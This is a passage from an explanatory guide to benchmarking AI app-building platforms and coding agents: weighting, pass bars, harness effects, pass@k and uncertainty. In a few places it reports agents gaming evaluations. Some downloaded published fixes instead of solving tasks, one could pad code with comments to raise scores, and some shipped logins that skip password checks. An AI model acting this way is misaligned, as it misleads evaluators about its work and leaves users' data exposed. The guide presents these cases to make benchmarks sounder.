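Deployment means making an application available to its real users. App-building platforms do much of this automatically, but a working web address doesn't prove that the clinic can start using the application. Somebody may still have to connect the real payment account, set up the email service, arrange backups and replace the test data.

The most useful measure is the time a competent person needs to get from the finished build to the first real booking. The clinic could give both applications to the same developer, with the same list of conditions for opening, and record the hours and the reason for each repair. Two developers working in opposite orders would be better, because developers differ and one who has just finished A's application will work faster on B's. If an application can't be made ready within a set limit, such as 40 hours, the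 benchmark should report that separately instead of recording the time as 40 hours.

A platform can make its application look more finished than it is by adding sample data or declaring it ready for production. The list of conditions should therefore include the steps that agents tend to leave undone. In the vulnerability study, 50 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities came from temporary code that nobody had finished. One live application let people log in without checking their passwords, with only a note in the code to add the check later. Another 72 vulnerabilities came from security steps the agent had left to the user. In one case, the user published a backup file containing customers' email addresses and encoded passwords, apparently without knowing that it had to be kept private.

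### When one fault counts several times

With so many metrics, a single fault can lower several scores. Suppose platform B's application doesn't give receptionists access to the doctors' calendars. It fails the workflow for moving an appointment, loses a point on the checklist of requested functions and needs more hours of repair. If all three measurements count towards the overall score, the same mistake lowers that score three times.

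Double counting can also reward the same trick several times. WebCoderBench scores errors that occur while the page is running like this:

score = max(0, 100 − 20e)

where e is the number of errors per thousand lines. An application with two errors in 1,000 lines scores 60. If the agent adds 1,000 lines of comments, e falls from 2 to 1 and the score rises to 80, assuming that the line count includes comments. The syntax metric uses the same formula, so it would rise too, and the comment metric would reach 100. Three scores would improve although the application worked no better than before.

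Metrics from the same tool can also overlap. Lighthouse supplies four of WebCoderBench's metrics: recommended practices, speed, accessibility and unused code. Unused code can slow a page down, which lowers the speed score as well as the unused-code score.

Correlations between scores across many artifacts can suggest overlaps but can't confirm them, because a good platform may be good at both security and design for unrelated reasons. A better test is to plant one fault in a working application and grade it again. If several scores fall, benchmark designers can keep the one closest to the fault as a primary metric and make the others diagnostic. For the missing calendar access, the failed workflow would count toward the score, and the hours of repair would be reported beside it.

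Some faults do deserve a heavier penalty. A missing database ruins almost everything the clinic needs, so B could reasonably lose points in several places. But the benchmark's designers should choose the size of that penalty, rather than let it depend on how many metrics happen to detect the fault.

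## Setting category weights, pass bars and targets

A benchmark that publishes one overall score has to decide how much each kind of quality counts. Suppose the clinic has tested platforms A and B in five categories, each scored from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

| Category | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 85 | 75 | +10 |
| Modification | 70 | 78 | −8 |
| Security | 45 | 70 | −25 |
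| Engineering | 55 | 60 | −5 |
| Design | 90 | 65 | +25 |

The usual way to combine them is a weighted mean:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the score in a category and w is its category weight, the share of the overall score that depends on it. The weights add up to 1. Two invented sets of weights give opposite winners:

| | Function | Modification | Security | Engineering | Design | Score of A | Score of B |
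|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 77.3 | 70.5 |
| Second set | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

The first set might suit someone who judges an application by opening it and trying it out, and the second might suit someone who has to run it for years.

### Putting the metrics on a common scale

The clinic can average these five scores only because they all run from 0 to 100 and a higher number is always better. Raw measurements rarely meet both conditions. Suppose the engineering scores were calculated from repair time, and a developer needed 18 hours to get A's application ready for use and 16 hours for B's. If 0 hours earns 100 points and 40 hours earns none, A scores 55 and B scores 60. If the clinic sets the zero at 80 hours instead, the scores become 77.5 and 80, and B's lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.5. For the ranking,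 that has the same effect as halving the weight of engineering. The published method should therefore include the end points of each scale as well as the weights.

*Benchmarking the Titans* (2026), which compares four models on 85 programming tasks, also inverts its metrics for code complexity and nesting depth so that simpler code scores higher.

A shared range from 0 to 100 doesn't settle everything, because the spread of the scores matters too. If every platform scores about 88 for accessibility, that metric has almost no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight. Liu and colleagues deal with this in WebCoderBench by converting every score into a z-score:

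z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is an application's score on a metric, μ is the average over all applications and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. An application one standard deviation above average gets +1 on any metric, so the weights have the influence their designers intended.

However, a z-score can make a trivial difference look large if nearly all the models score the same. It also depends on which other models are tested, since adding one very weak model changes both the mean and the standard deviation. GPT-5-High came first on WebCoderBench with an overall score of 13.81%, which means 0.138 standard deviations above average. Readers can't tell from that score whether its applications were good enough to use. Fixed end points are better for setting targets or comparing scores from one year to the next.

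### Four ways to choose the weights

With **equal weights**, how much each quality counts depends on how the designers divided up the list. *Benchmarking the Titans* averages five components equally: correctness, complexity, nesting, naming style and professionalism. Correctness therefore counts for 20%, and the other 80% concerns how the code is written. In principle, tidy code that never gives a right answer could score 80 out of 100. If the clinic split design into "layout" and "colour", design would rise from one fifth of an equally weighted score to one third, even though nobody had decided that it mattered more.

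Setting weights by expert judgment makes the priorities explicit. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on tasks drawn from real use, sorts eleven dimensions into three groups and gives the groups expert-informed weights of 50% for accuracy, 35% for code quality and 15% for user experience. If a dimension doesn't apply to a task, the researchers divide each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights, which keeps their proportions. For a task with no user interface, accuracy would count for 0.50/0.85, or about 59%, and code quality for about 41%.

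This rule is sensible when the task itself makes a dimension irrelevant, but it would be a mistake when the agent's own choices left nothing to score, as with WebCoderBench's metric for images and video. Expert weights also depend on the experts' jobs. Three security consultants would probably choose quite different weights for the clinic than three designers would.

**Weights fitted to users' preferences** replace a few experts with a survey. Liu and colleagues did this for WebCoderBench as follows:

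1. They asked staff at their industrial partner, the company that had supplied the user requests, to rank the nine perspectives by importance and then rank the metrics within each one. This was easier than putting 24 metrics in order at once.
2. The survey ran for three days and drew 899 responses. The researchers kept only those that had taken more than two minutes, which left 141.
3. They turned the rankings into weights with the Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each position. With nine perspectives, first place earns eight points and last place none, so each person distributes 36 points. The two designers in the survey had 72 points between them, and visual quality got 15, so its weight among designers was 15/72, or 20.8%.
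4. They multiplied each metric's weight within its perspective by the weight of the perspective.
5. They multiplied each z-score by its metric's weight and added up the results.

Across all 141 people, the weights ranged only from 9.0% for visual quality to 13.8% for providing the requested functions. With nine perspectives, equal weights would have been 11.1% each, so the survey results were close to equal weighting. This is partly because of the method. Even if everyone had ranked the requested functions first, their weight would have been only 8/36, or 22.2%. A ranking records which of two things someone prefers, but not by how much.

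The choice of respondents also mattered. They included 39 operations staff, 23 developers and 22 legal staff, but only two designers. Product managers gave the requested functions 17.3%, while data scientists gave them 11.5%. All the respondents worked for one company, and they may not want the same things as the people who typed the requests.

Researchers could instead show people pairs of finished applications, ask which they prefer, and fit the weights that best predict their choices. This would measure how much function people will give up for a better design. Neither kind of survey is much use for weighting security, because users can't see it. The clinic's patients might well produce something like the first set of weights, even though they would be the ones harmed if their records leaked.

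**Severity of failure** is the fourth basis. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) covers programs that use PETSc, a library for large scientific calculations. Its default weights are 0.35 for correctness, 0.20 for proper use of the library, and 0.15 each for performance, code and appropriateness. The researchers gave the first two the most weight because a failure in either can invalidate scientific results. They describe the weights as the benchmark's policy and let users change them.

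The clinic can go further and estimate the costs in money. Suppose it expects a ten-point shortfall to cost the following over the first year, all invented:

| Category | Cost of ten missing points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Function | $3,000 | 0.30 |
| Modification | $2,500 | 0.25 |
| Security | $2,000 | 0.20 |
| Engineering | $1,500 | 0.15 |
| Design | $1,000 | 0.10 |

Dividing each cost by the total of $10,000 gives the second set of weights. Each point short of 100 in the overall score now corresponds to $1,000, so A's shortfall of 30.75 points corresponds to $30,750 and B's shortfall of 28.5 points to $28,500. If A's subscription were $3,000 a year cheaper than B's, A would be the better buy, because the saving would exceed the $2,250 difference.

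The estimates are guesses that somebody has to defend. Prices from a real market are firmer. SWE-Lancer, which Tran and colleagues compare with their own benchmark, consists of freelance jobs worth $1 million in total. Scoring an agent by the money it would have earned weights each job by its price. However, that price measures what a client would pay for success, and a failure on a low-priced job can still cost the client a lot.

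For a buyer such as the clinic, cost of failure is the best of the four methods because the buyer has to say what would go wrong. Designers of a public benchmark don't know their readers' costs, so they should publish the category scores and let readers apply their own weights. In either case, the designers should fix the weights before they see any results, partly so that nobody can choose them to favour a particular product.

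### When a high score makes up for a low one

In a weighted mean, ten extra points for design can cancel ten missing points for security if the two have equal weights. A geometric mean makes this harder. It multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

With five equal weights, this is the fifth root of the product of the scores. A harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, penalizes low scores even more. For the clinic, with equal weights:

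| Type of mean | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| Geometric | 66.8 | 69.3 |
| Harmonic | 64.5 | 69.0 |

B's scores are close together, so its three means are similar. A has a 45 and a 90, so its mean drops as the penalty for uneven results grows.

With the geometric mean, A would also gain more from adding ten points to security than to design. Raising design from 90 to 100 would increase its overall score from 66.8 to 68.2, while raising security from 45 to 55 would increase it to 69.5. With an arithmetic mean, either improvement would add two points.

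A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and when a score is close to zero, a small measurement error can change the result a lot. The method also can't handle z-scores, half of which are typically negative. It still requires choosing weights, and with the first set of weights, A still leads by 75.5 to 70.2.

When a shortcoming is so serious that no other strength should make up for it, a gate is the clearer solution. A gate is a minimum score that an artifact must reach on one metric, whatever its other scores. A security gate at 60 excludes A, which scores 45 on security, under both sets of weights. B passes and is then compared on its overall score.

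A gate can exclude an application that scores 59 and admit one that scores 61, although the difference may be a single check that the grader got wrong. The clinic should therefore repeat the failed checks before excluding a platform. It should also publish any excluded platform's scores, so that readers can see the results of setting the gate elsewhere. The PETSc framework reports gate failures and category scores beside the overall score, which serves the same purpose.

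A gate on an average can also let through the fault it was meant to catch. B could have scored its 70 for security while failing the check that one patient can't open another's records. It is safer to list specific checks that every application must pass. The list has to be short, because requiring no vulnerabilities at all would have excluded 91% of the live applications examined in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*.

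### Testing how much the ranking depends on the weights

Even carefully chosen weights are only one reasonable choice among many, so designers should recalculate the ranking with other weights and report how often it changes. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents for data science, is a good example. It normally gives 30% of the weight to an agent's reasoning, 30% to its code and 40% to its final result. The researchers also tried all 66 combinations of weights in steps of 10 percentage points, including those that ignored one or two of the three scores.

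Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in 60 of the 66 weight combinations. MiMo-V2-Pro came first in the other six, which gave the most weight to code. The thirteen agents form 78 pairs, and no combination reversed the order of more than about six pairs. A reader can trust the ranking without agreeing with the exact weights, unless they care about almost nothing but code.

The clinic's comparison is much less stable. If every category gets at least 0.1 and the weights change in steps of 0.1, there are 126 possible combinations. A leads in 54 and B in 72. Splitting them by one question explains most of the disagreement:

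| | A leads | B leads |
|---|---|---|
| Design has more weight than security | 42 | 4 |
| Security has at least as much weight as design | 12 | 68 |

So the clinic doesn't need five exact weights. It mainly has to decide whether design matters more to it than security.

For two platforms, it's also possible to calculate exactly where the order changes. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), which tests how faithfully agents build games from written designs, points out that the gap between two agents changes in a straight line as the weights change. For the clinic, A leads whenever

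10 × function + 25 × design > 8 × modification + 25 × security + 5 × engineering

where each word stands for that category's weight and each number is the difference in scores. Starting from the second set of weights, moving 0.05 from security to design is enough to put A in front, by 71.5 to 71.25. If a shift that small reverses the order, the honest headline is that the two platforms are about equal overall and good at different things.

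The order of some agents in the game benchmark also depends on the weights. The benchmark gives equal weight to reading the source code, replaying set scenarios and playing freely. GPT-5.6-Sol beat GPT-5.5 on replays by 56.1 to 51.6 but did worse on the other two, so giving replays more weight changes their order. The three kinds of evidence also aren't equally trustworthy. In one game, the judge that read the source code gave full marks to the code for the final score, but when the game ran, it was about to submit a fixed score of 2,760 for a player who had earned 4,869 points. This is a good reason for anyone who wants working software to give running the application more weight than reading its code.

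The test should also cover the scoring rule. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks in which agents make existing programs run faster. Eight entries appeared on both, and the two official rankings disagreed on the order of nine of the 28 pairs. The researchers then rescored the agents' existing GSO results with SWE-fficiency's rule, a harmonic mean, and the number of disagreements rose to 11, even though both rankings now used the same rule.

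Some weights are hidden in the choice of tasks. Vibe Code Bench averages over applications, so each application counts equally, whether it has 6 workflows or 23. One workflow in the shortest list therefore counts almost four times as much as one in the longest. The mix of applications matters even more. In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex led Claude Opus 4.6 by 61.8% to 57.6%, but Tran and colleagues' results by category were:

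| Category | Applications | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tools | 12 | 76.9% | 56.6% |
| Products for a lone founder | 22 | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Internal business tools | 16 | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The overall lead came entirely from the 12 personal tools. On the other 38 applications, which a clinic would care about most, Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead by about one point, too little to call a real difference. Xu and colleagues found something similar when agents rebuilt existing software in SWE-Recreation. The same two systems led on both websites and Android applications, but the order of the others depended on the mix.

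### How many substeps must succeed

The function score also depends heavily on the pass bar, the share of substeps that must succeed for a workflow to pass. Tran and colleagues originally set it at 90% to "tolerate minor non-critical errors". They graded whole workflows instead of pooling all the substeps, so that easy successes elsewhere couldn't mask a broken core function.

Suppose a workflow has ten substeps, and each succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.97¹⁰, or 73.7%. The chance that exactly one fails is 10 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹, or 22.8%. A 90% bar accepts both outcomes, so the workflow passes 96.5% of the time. A 100% bar accepts only the first. The difference grows as the application gets less reliable:

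| Success rate of each substep | Passes a 90% bar | Passes a 100% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| 97% | 96.5% | 73.7% |
| 95% | 91.4% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 73.6% | 34.9% |

A 90% bar also affects short and long workflows differently. A workflow with nine substeps fails if one substep fails, because 8/9 is only 88.9%, while a workflow with ten can have one failure and still pass. If each substep has a 97% success rate, adding a tenth raises the chance of passing from 76.0% to 96.5%, even though the application has more to do.

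The bigger problem is that the bar counts every substep equally, however serious the failure. In the clinic's ten-substep workflow for deposits, substep 9 checks that a patient can't book a slot someone else has paid for. If only that substep fails, the workflow scores exactly 90% and passes, even though the application allows double bookings.

A 100% bar closes that loophole but is much more sensitive to grading errors. If a browser evaluator wrongly fails 1% of working substeps, a perfect ten-substep workflow fails a 100% bar 9.6% of the time and a 90% bar only 0.4% of the time. A strict bar therefore needs more accurate grading. Designers who want to tolerate cosmetic faults can leave those substeps out of the pass rule and report them separately, instead of allowing any one failure in ten.

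### The regrading of November 2026

By 11 November 2026, Vibe Code Bench was running out of room at the top. Tran and colleagues' leaderboard for that date has seven models above 90%, all within four points of one another. On 23 November, Vals AI regraded the existing applications with a 100% bar. The scores for the three leaders, with the later figures taken from the leaderboard of 3 December, were:

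| Model | 90% bar, old grading | 100% bar, new grading | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.77% | 83.52% | 10.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.39% | 80.88% | 11.51 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.91% | 75.36% | 16.55 |

The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon grew from 1.9 points to 8.2. Some models also changed places. GPT-6.1 Terra had been 23rd with 84.00%, almost eight points behind Gemini 4 Argon, and is now above it. Gemini 4 Argon may have fallen behind because more of its workflows had a single small fault and still passed under the old bar.

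However, the stricter bar arrived in the same release as the second judge, the new browser evaluator and the repaired checks. The bar could only lower scores, the second judge could only raise them, and the other two changes could have done either. The two tables therefore don't show how much of the fall was due to the bar.

Failures weren't spread evenly across workflows. If every workflow had ten independent substeps, a model that passed 93.77% of workflows at the 90% bar would pass only about 65% at the 100% bar. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 83.52%. The second judge may account for part of the difference, but substeps also tend to fail together, for example after a broken sign-in. Workflows with several failures had already missed the 90% bar, so raising it didn't change their results.

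Vals AI could separate the effects with little extra work by applying both pass bars to the same stored verdicts. Any benchmark that records a result for each substep can do this, and publishing both figures would show readers whether a model's failures are mostly near misses.

The strictest pass bar applies to the whole product. In ViBench 2.0, one failed test plan fails the build, and none of the open-weight models that Catasta tested delivered a fully working product. Such a bar can show progress among the top models that a softer bar would understate. Over three releases of one model family, the share of builds of the public products that fully worked on a single attempt rose from 3% to 53%. But the strict bar can't rank weaker models that all score zero, so the share of test plans passed is still worth reporting.

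### Where a target comes from

A target threshold is the score on a metric that a benchmark defines as good enough. *SWE-WebDevBench* sets a security target of 90%, and none of the six platforms in its sample scored above 65%. The target was a choice, and if it had been 60%, the same measurements could have supported a headline about a platform that met it.

Designers can defensibly base a target on how the checks were built. If independent developers can pass every test, as Vals AI intended, 100% is a reasonable target, since a competent developer could have avoided every failure. Designers can test this assumption by having developers build a few of the applications. If good developers average 92%, the missing 8% probably reflects problems with the checks or the grader more than with the agents.

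Human performance can also be the target. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of human-written fixes, so a 90% target for AI-written fixes would have been higher than people achieved. But matching people isn't always enough. For example, even if most small clinics' websites are insecure, that wouldn't justify accepting another insecure one.

A buyer can base a target on the consequences of failure. Suppose the clinic takes 1,000 bookings a month, and its receptionists have time to sort out five that go wrong. Its target is then for 99.5% of bookings to succeed. About 600 test bookings in a row without a failure would be fairly strong evidence that the application meets this target. A score of 99.5% on workflows wouldn't measure the same thing, because a workflow that fails may fail for every patient.

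Some targets come from law and published standards. If the clinic has to meet a particular level of the accessibility guidelines, the target is to meet every requirement at that level, so an average score of 88 isn't enough.

The seriousness of a missed target depends on which checks failed. Suppose a security score is the share of 20 checks passed. A score of 65% then means seven failed checks, not a 35% chance of a break-in. An application that failed only two checks would meet a 90% target, even if one of those failures let any patient read everyone's records. Another could miss the target because of seven faults that only an administrator could exploit. The benchmark should therefore list failed checks by severity and use a gate for those that no application may fail.

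The grader's error rate and the number of checks limit which targets make sense. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of working functions, a perfect application scores about 95% and would reach a 98% target only if the grader happened to make fewer errors than usual. With only ten checks, scores move in steps of ten points, so a target of 91% is the same as a target of 100%.

A target with none of these reasons behind it can make a result sound like a failure or a success, but it doesn't help the clinic decide whether to open for bookings. Designers who can't justify a target should publish the score without it, or state the consequence directly, such as "at this level, expect a developer to spend two days on security repairs before launch".

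## Running a fair comparison and stating its uncertainty

Suppose platform A's first build of the clinic's application passes nine of twelve workflows and platform B's passes six. A may be the better product, or it may have had more time or a lucky build. Testing both under equal conditions rules out a difference in time, and repeating the builds shows how much the scores vary by chance.

### Conditions to settle before the first run

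The clinic should write down its rules before it sees any results:

| Condition | Rule for both platforms |
|---|---|
| Version | Record the subscription plan, the product version and the model, if the platform shows them |
| Date | Build on the same days, alternating between A and B |
| Harness and settings | Leave everything at the default and record any exception |
| Time and money | Set the same limits and report how much each build used |
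| Follow-up messages | Answer questions from one prepared sheet and count them |
| Attempts | Fix the number of builds and the rule for combining their scores |

The date matters because these products change quickly. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a finding that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day. A platform may also change its model without telling customers, in which case the clinic can identify the version only by the date.

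Identical limits can still affect systems differently. Tran and colleagues report that, under Vibe Code Bench's five-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 21 minutes per application, GPT-5.3-Codex took 76 and GLM-5 took 224. A one-hour limit would have made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 but would probably have left GLM-5 with mostly unfinished applications. Spending limits can also affect systems differently. On Vals AI's leaderboard of 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 83.5% to 79.5%, but its average cost per application was $22.13, compared with $3.23 for GPT-6.2 Sol. A limit of $5 per application could well change their order.

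Settings also affect models differently. When Tran and colleagues varied reasoning effort on 20 applications, more effort raised the scores of the GPT model and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not those of Claude Opus 4.6, which can adjust its own effort to the task. The researchers therefore gave each model the highest level available.

A fair comparison also needs a rule on internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs on public bug-fixing tasks, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

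Follow-up messages are harder to equalize. For App-Bench, AfterQuery told every tool to make its own technical decisions and ask no questions, and people stepped in only to supply keys and login details for outside services. This rule is easy to apply equally, but it gives no credit to a platform that would have asked a useful question. With a sheet of prepared answers, the clinic can allow questions and still treat A and B alike. If either platform asks what happens to the deposit when a receptionist cancels, it gets the same answer, word for word. If the sheet doesn't cover a question, the clinic tells the platform to use its own judgment.

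### One harness for all, or each product as sold

Running every model in the same harness is the usual way to compare models, but the choice of harness can decide the winner. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tested models on 731 public bug-fixing tasks. Its standard harness, Terminus-2, gives a model only a command line. CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and compared the results with the developers' published scores:

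| Model | Developer's figure | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4.3 in the developers' own figures. For GPT-5, CAIS found a gap of 25 points between the two harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists two more scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, 45.9% in another standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

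Smaller gaps than these may be noise, because most such comparisons run each combination once. Liu and Han checked this by running seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeating runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Repeating a run also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%.

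No harness was best for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of 445 tasks, apparently because it didn't resume responses that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in other harnesses, so a developer's own harness doesn't always bring the advantage that CAIS found for OpenAI's models.

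Harnesses can differ much more in token use than in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates were within 8 points across the harnesses, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

A benchmark that ranks models should therefore use one common harness, repeat some runs unchanged, and test at least the leading models in a second harness. If the order changes, the ranking applies to combinations of model and harness rather than to models alone. A benchmark for buyers should test each product as sold, with its default settings. These harness studies cover bug fixing and command-line work, so the effects may be larger or smaller for whole applications, where a platform's templates, hosting and database also affect the result.

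### One attempt, the best of several, or all of them

Scoring a single attempt shows what a customer can expect from one try. A best-of-k rule, often written pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The strictest rule, pass^k, requires all k to succeed.

In an invented example, platform A has a 60% chance of success on every task. Platform B always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest:

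| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% | 60% |
| Best of three | 93.6% | 60% |
| All three | 21.6% | 60% |

A's chance of at least one success in three builds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and its chance of three successes is 0.6³, or about 22%. A is the better choice for someone who can test three builds and discard two, and B is better for someone who needs the same request to work every time.

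Real rankings change in the same way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of tasks, the highest share of any model, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts on only 17.6%, compared with 47.5% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for single attempts and second for success on every attempt. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports all three measures for three attempts, and its scores are two to three times as high under the most lenient measure as under the strictest.

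A stable average can also hide unreliable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 scenarios. The agent's overall score barely changed between runs, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet it passed the formal checks every time in 15 scenarios, failed every time in one, and had mixed results in the other 16.

Benchmarks can estimate pass@k from more than k attempts. If c of n attempts succeeded, then

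pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose two of five builds work. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and only one of them contains no working build, so the estimate for best of three is 90%. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, an estimate of zero doesn't mean that success is impossible. A platform with a 45% chance of success would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

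App-Bench uses best-of-three scoring. AfterQuery gave ten tools three attempts at each of six tasks, 180 builds in total, and counted only each tool's best build for each task. In AfterQuery's example, a tool that scores 25, 0 and 30 out of 40 gets 30, although its average is 18.3. The zero is for an application that failed to deploy, and it doesn't affect the result.

Best-of-three scoring assumes the customer can tell which build is best. AfterQuery could, because it had tested every build against the full list of features. The clinic would have to pay for three builds and test them all as thoroughly. The rule also favours tools whose results vary more. AfterQuery found that coding assistants varied more than app-building platforms, so the rule probably helped the assistants. Even so, the five platforms averaged 51.2% and the five assistants 36.8%.

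The published scores are all consistent with a total of 151 points, with Orchids first at 116 and Claude Code second at 102. These points aren't independent, because one broken sign-in can make an application lose many at once. The 14-point lead could therefore come largely from one or two of the six tasks. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with average scores from 27.6% for a hospital dashboard to 65.4% for a financial one. AfterQuery's website still showed this December 2025 ranking in July 2026.

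### Luck in building and luck in grading

Two runs of the same benchmark can differ because the agent built a different application or because the evaluator graded the same application differently. Tran and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for Vibe Code Bench, using six specifications and three models. To measure variation in building, they had each model build every application five times, and the evaluator graded each build once. To measure variation in grading, they had the evaluator grade a single build of each application from each model five times. Each part took 90 gradings.

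| Model | Average over five builds | Average over five gradings of one build |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 |

The figure after each ± is the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move an average from its true value. Tran and colleagues attribute 92.5% of the variance to building for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These shares match those calculated from the squared standard errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the calculation is 5² / (5² + 3²) = 73.5%.

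The calculation counts some of the grading noise twice, because the scores of the five builds already include it. After subtracting the grading variance, building's share of the variance is (5² − 3²) / 5², or 64%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about 92% and 91% for the other two. Building is still the larger source of variation for all three.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's frozen applications scored almost twice as high as its rebuilt ones, a difference of 18 points, so relying on one set of builds is risky. Either the frozen builds were unusually good or the two sets differed in some other way. Regrading would not have revealed this difference, because the five gradings agreed closely with one another. Money for repeats is therefore better spent on new builds, although a few regradings can help detect an unstable evaluator. Neither new builds nor regradings reveal a mistake that the evaluator makes every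 time.

Scores on larger benchmarks also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The score for the same model and harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, a difference at least as large as many published improvements.

### Working out the error bars

The standard error of Vibe Code Bench's average over 50 applications is

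SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the application scores and n is the number of applications. In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex led with 61.77 ± 4.71, so its standard deviation was 4.71 × √50, or about 33 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from about 52% to 71%.

Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 57.57 ± 4.37. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the 4.2-point gap is

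√(4.71² + 4.37²) = 6.4

The gap is smaller than its standard error. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. By contrast, GPT-5.3-Codex's lead of 29.7 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than four times its standard error. The caution about small gaps also applies to the December leaderboard, where only 4.3 points separate second place from ninth.

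Calculating the error from the 473 workflows instead of the 50 applications would make it too small, because workflows in the same application tend to fail together. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the result would be about 2.2 points, less than half the published figure.

The standard error includes the chance variation that comes with having only one build per application, because that variation adds to the spread of scores. It does not include consistent grading mistakes. It also treats the specifications as a random sample of everything people might request, although the benchmark's designers chose them.

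Stating a benchmark score's uncertainty accurately can require a wide interval. In September 2026, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* for Google's Android programming benchmark listed GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 28.0% on 30 tasks, with an interval from 13.3% to 42.0%. The same row names the harness and gives the time and cost of a full run, which covers most of what readers need.

### Comparing application by application

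The calculation above ignores the fact that both models built the same 50 applications. A hard specification lowers both scores, so much of the variation cancels out when each application is compared separately. Five invented applications show how much this can matter:

| Application | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
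| 5 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 58 | 52 | 6 |

A is slightly but consistently better. The differences in the last column range only from 4 to 8, and their average of six points has a standard error of 0.8. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would give the same six-point gap a standard error of 20 points.

Tasks account for much of the variation in real results. In a comparison of three models in three harnesses on 642 bug-fixing tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variance in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness.

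The benefit depends on the correlation r between the two sets of application scores. For the two leaders in March 2026,

SE of the gap = √(4.71² + 4.37² − 2r × 4.71 × 4.37)

The standard error of the gap is 4.1 points if r = 0.6 and 2.9 if r = 0.8. The correlation would have to be almost 0.9 for the 4.2-point gap to reach twice its standard error. Comparing the agents by application is therefore more precise, but it probably wouldn't settle which one did better.

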